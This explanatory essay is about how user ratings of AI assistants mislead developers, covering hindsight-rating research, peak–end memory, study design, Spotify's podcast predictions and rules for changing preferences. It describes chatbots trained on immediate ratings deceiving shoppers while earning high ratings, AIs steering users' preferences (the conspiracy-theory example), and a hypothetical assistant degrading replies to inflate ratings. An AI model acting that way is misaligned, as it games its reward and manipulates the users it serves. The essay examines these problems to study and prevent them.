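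These accounts don't show that anyone adapted. OpenAI published no series of ratings from the same users, so we can't tell whether people who enjoyed the flattery on Friday had tired of it by Sunday or the complaints came from people who disliked it from the start. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the votes may explain only part of the problem. But the episode shows that immediate approval can mislead a developer, even when votes and a trial with real users agree.

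OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight but didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction. A developer could wait to ask for a rating until the user knows how the advice turned out, or until she has used the assistant for a while.

### Rating an answer after seeing the outcome

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess where it will lead, and the advice itself can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by showing the rater a simulated outcome first. A user talks to the AI and makes a decision, another model (the world model) simulates what happens next, and the rater then judges the AI's help.

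The researchers distinguish two values of a conversation. Utility here means how good the consequences are for the user.

foresight value = average utility over the outcomes the rater expects after the conversation

hindsight value = average utility over outcomes that the world model simulates without seeing the conversation

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot assures her that a cheap one has it. She buys it, 90% sure that it will suit her. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the television lacks 8K, the hindsight value is −1. A more persuasive chatbot can raise the foresight value, but the hindsight value would still be −1.

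Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, so the chatbot gains nothing by making products sound better than they are. It could still gain by steering customers towards products that the world model overrates, so an inaccurate model can introduce bias.

Their main test was an online shop with ten kinds of product. The customer chooses among three items and needs one particular feature. The chatbot can see each item's price and eight features, while the customer has to ask. Utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the feature. Otherwise it is

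utility = price of the cheapest suitable item / price she paid

If two televisions have 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one is worth 1 and buying the dearer one 0.77.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They trained small open models on them with DPO and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. In the hindsight version, raters learned whether the purchased item had the required feature. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

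| Training method | When raters judged | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet customers gave the chatbot nearly perfect ratings. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, PPO training on hindsight ratings still gave a positive utility of 0.12.

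Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, simulated all the raters and customers in these training experiments. To check its judgments, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten. Ten scenarios are few, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 tries.

A separate study tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their needs, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the item.

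| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. The differences afterwards were large. The study included many customers, but it covered only ten scenarios, all with prewritten replies.

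Hindsight ratings also help only with outcomes that raters see. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told her that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She would learn that her purchase met her needs, but not that she had overpaid.

RLHS corrects wrong predictions, which are a different problem from adaptation. The misleading chatbot's ratings fell by more than a point within minutes, too quickly for anyone's taste to have changed. So when a delayed rating is lower than an immediate one, the user may have found out that the answer was wrong, rather than become bored or stricter.

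The theory behind RLHS also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as raters see further into the future. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before and its reward can vary by 1, unseen outcomes can change the comparison by up to 3.1 after ten steps, but by only 0.05 after fifty. The proof would fail if the user's preferences changed over those fifty steps. With hindsight, Ana could see that four friendly paragraphs had hidden a mistake. But to learn that the joke becomes tedious, she would need to hear it thirty times, or a simulator would have to predict her boredom accurately.

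### What waiting does to a rating

Real users who give their ratings later answer from memory. Kahneman and several colleagues found that people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, which is called the peak–end rule, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. In an early experiment, described in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, though less. Most then chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain in total.

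In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the idea on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it, so the procedure ended with milder pain. These patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. The length of the procedure hardly affected how much discomfort patients remembered.

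An assistant can benefit from the same pattern. Suppose a user would rate five conversations with assistant X at 5 each, and five with assistant Y at 3, 4, 4, 7 and 6. X has the higher average, 5 to 4.8. If she remembered only the best and last conversations with each assistant and averaged those, she would give X a 5 and Y a 6.5. Training on such ratings would reward one excellent answer and a warm goodbye more than consistent quality.

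But memory is rarely that selective. In the colonoscopy trial, later ratings correlated more strongly with the average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the last three minutes (0.33). *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, likewise reports that the average, the peak and the end each help predict later ratings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the peak–end pattern is weaker for ordinary days without strong feelings, and that it fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. People then rely more on general knowledge of what such events are like. A survey sent two months after a conversation may therefore measure what users think of chatbots in general.

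Remembered satisfaction still helps predict what people will do. Among patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% came back for another over the following years, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the mildest. Remembered satisfaction, though biased, may be the right thing for a developer to measure when predicting whether users will return, but it is less reliable for judging how good each reply was.

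Delay also changes who answers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 30% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others reply to a survey, the developer receives 150 favourable answers and 50 unfavourable ones, so satisfaction appears to be 75%. If unhappy users become less likely to reply each month, satisfaction will seem to rise even if nobody's opinion changes.

Finally, a late rating is hard to trace to a particular reply. An assistant may have given a user 200 replies in a month, and her rating for the month doesn't show which of them mattered. Suppose one better reply raises the monthly rating by 0.01 points, and ratings vary between users with a standard deviation of 1 point. A developer would need about 157,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a new version of the assistant improves every reply and raises the monthly rating by 0.2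 points, about 400 users per group are enough. Late ratings are therefore much better suited to choosing between versions than to labelling single replies.

### Following the same people

To learn how judgments change with use, a developer has to question the same people repeatedly and separate changes in their taste from changes in how they use the rating scale. No published study of AI assistants appears to have used every part of the following design, and the numbers in it are only illustrative.

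The developer recruits 1,600 people at once and randomly assigns half to start now and half to start in eight weeks. In each half, 400 people get a warm assistant and 400 get a plain one. In week eight, before the late starters begin, everyone rates the same saved replies that nobody has seen before. Half of these replies are warm and half are plain.

| Group in week eight | Saved warm replies | Saved plain replies |
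|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the warm assistant | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Not yet started | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Random start dates avoid the problem of newcomers who arrive with different standards. The two groups were alike on average when they joined and have lived through the same eight weeks of news and rival products, so any difference between them should come from using the assistant.

In this example, users of the warm assistant rate plain replies 0.4 points lower and warm replies 1 point lower than people who have not started using it. General strictness can explain a 0.4-point difference for both styles, but the other 0.6 points are specific to warmth.

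This subtraction assumes that a stricter rater lowers all scores equally. She might instead have come to see her own assistant's style as ordinary, and so rate it closer to the middle of the scale. The four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues could not rule this out. The developer should therefore also ask everyone to choose between a warm and a plain reply to the same prompt. If long-term users choose the warm reply less often than the others, their use of the scale can't be the whole explanation.

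To find out whether the change lasts, the developer randomly switches half of the early starters to the other assistant for four weeks and repeats the test. If people were only tired of warmth, those who switched away from it should have regained more of their liking for it than those who kept the warm assistant. A plain assistant may seem especially cold just after a warm one, so ratings from the first few days after the switch would partly reflect the contrast between the two.

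The developer most needs the opinions of people who stop using the assistant, so the study should let them stop but pay them to complete the tests anyway. It should also compare the groups as originally assigned. If 10% of people don't complete the tests and the rest give an average rating of 5 on a seven-point scale, the average for everyone must lie between 4.6 and 5.2. If half don't complete them, it could be anywhere from 3 to 6.

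With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between people, having 400 people per group gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. After the switch, each group has only 200 people, so the smallest difference the study could reliably detect rises to about 0.4 points. The design is expensive, but no larger than the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

### Predicting lasting satisfaction from early signs

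If a developer had to wait months for a study's results, even a good study would be out of date for the next model. Recommender systems have the same problem with new content. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep listening to. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) measure this as the number of days a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. Waiting for the full count means that no new show can be judged for about two months. Judging a show by whether listeners return the next day is faster but less accurate.

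The researchers' solution is to update a prediction each day as listening data arrive. They first learn from older shows how early listening relates to the final count. For a single early measurement, the update comes to

new estimate = old estimate + c / (s + v/n) × (early listening − expected early listening)

Here c is the covariance between early listening and the final count, or how strongly the two rise and fall together across shows. The variance of early listening is s between shows and v between listeners of one show, and n is the number of listeners so far.

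Suppose listeners return to a typical show on 3.4 days in total, including one day in the first week, and return to a new show on 1.5 days in its first week. With c at 0.5, s at 0.25 and v at 2.5, the estimated total for the new show rises to 3.9 days if it has ten listeners and to 4.4 if it has 1,000. The formula gives less weight to a strong start among a few listeners because it could easily be luck.

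For a show with many listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation in the final count, and a month explained 95%. In simulations with 200 real shows, an algorithm that used only next-day listening did well for about a month but then settled on shows that were not the best. An algorithm that waited for complete counts did badly for the first 60 days. The method with daily updates performed nearly as well as one that was given each final count immediately.

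Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, an extended version of the work, report a two-month test within a system that serves hundreds of millions of Spotify users. Both versions of the recommender ranked shows by

score = chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening if she does

A show that 10% of users would try, and then hear on three days, scores 0.3. A show that 6% would try, and then hear on eight days, scores 0.48 and ranks higher. The existing version waited 60 days to estimate the number of days and used a standard value for newer shows. The new version updated its estimate as data arrived.

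For recently released shows, each recommendation led to nearly 30% more first listens and over 50% more listening in the next 60 days. Across all shows, each recommendation led to 7% more days of listening but slightly fewer first listens, so a developer who counted only first listens would have rejected the better system. The test did not include the part of the original algorithm that deliberately recommends shows whose appeal is uncertain, so the gains come from the predictions.

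Similar predictions for AI assistants would need complete data on earlier assistants. In another simulation, the method lost most of its advantage when the researchers replaced the patterns from older shows with an uninformative starting guess. A new style may also lose its appeal faster than older ones did. If past assistants kept their early lead, a prediction based on them would be too high for a warm assistant whose lead shrinks with use. The developer would need long-term studies of several styles before it could use early signs to shorten the wait.

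Spotify could also trace listening to a recommendation more easily, because a podcast has its own listening record, whereas an AI reply leaves no separate trace over the following two months. Spotify credited a recommendation with later listening only if the user first tried the show by clicking on it there. This measure also needs no survey, since a listener who never returns counts as zero. However, it measures whether people return to a product, which is closer to wanting it than to liking it.

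When the early signs become the training reward, a language model can learn to produce whatever raises them, whereas a podcast stays the same when Spotify changes its ranking. If friendly questions at the end of a conversation bring people back the next day, training would encourage those questions whether or not they make anyone more satisfied two months later. The developer would have to keep measuring some long-term outcomes to check whether the early signs still predict them.

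### Which moment's preference should count

Even if a developer could measure Ana's preferences perfectly every day, the assistant would still need a rule for what to do when her preferences on different days conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it overrules what Alice wanted at the other time.

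Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward with one that depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. The same action can be worth −100 to a person in one state and 100 in another, so the developer has to decide which value counts.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he values the first one at −100, but seeing it changes him so that he values each later one at 100. If the developer trains the AI to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the AI would score by leaving him alone. The best strategy under this objective is therefore to change Bob, who objects at the start but is sincerely satisfied by the end.

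Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the preferences that count, and find a flaw in each:

| Rule | Whose preferences count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI can gain by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
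| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI has no reason to help people improve on that path, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
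| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Someone has to decide what is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have, all of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Any serious disagreement may leave inaction as the only choice |

An AI that relies on a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please, but it may still change him in the course of giving him what he first wanted. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and with encouragement he would become one, but he would then hate the life. An AI that follows his initial preferences would push him into it and keep him there.

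Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to the final-reward rule because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Delaying the ratings gives the user time to discover a false claim, as in the shopping study, but it also gives the assistant even more time to change the user's preferences before the rating. This conflict doesn't arise in RLHS, which assumes that the user's preferences never change. Discounting old labels, as non-stationary DPO does, follows the user's latest preferences regardless of how they formed.

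The length of time over which the AI maximises its reward also matters. Suppose an assistant could either earn a satisfaction rating of 5 from Ana every day, or spend ten days lowering her expectations, with ratings of 3, and then earn a 6 every day for the same quality of work. Lowering her expectations loses 10 points over 20 days, breaks even at 30 days, and gains 30 points over 60 days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than before it, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough period.

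Optimizing over a short period doesn't prevent harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. A recommender optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one optimized over the next month may learn that clickbait loses users' trust. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI has promised to do, could therefore reduce flattery that users soon tire of but increase the reward for slower kinds of influence.

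Parducci's formula for average ratings suggests that little influence might be needed. Suppose an assistant's replies range in quality from 5 to 7 and average 6. With equal weight on range and rank, the formula predicts an average rating of 4.0 on a seven-point scale. If the assistant replaces one ordinary reply in twenty with a terrible one of quality 1, average quality drops to 5.75, but the predicted rating rises to 4.9 because the range now extends down to 1. An AI that maximised ratings over a long period could in principle learn to disappoint people occasionally. Nobody has reported an assistant doing this, and a real user might leave after the terrible reply.

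The examples from Carroll and colleagues are also deliberately simple. They prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often this would happen with real users. The researchers assume that the AI's designers know every preference a person could have and how it would change, and conclude that the choice is difficult even then. They also don't want to forbid all influence, since people use a tutor or a therapy chatbot in order to change.

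Following Ana's preference at each moment seems reasonable for jokes. The rule becomes dangerous when the assistant is also rewarded for shaping what she will prefer later. To detect such shaping, a developer needs to know how people's preferences would have changed without the assistant. The natural-shifts and constrained rules require the same knowledge, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to establish in practice. The late starters in a study with random start dates would provide an estimate of the average change in a group, but this would not show whether the assistant had changed Ana in particular.
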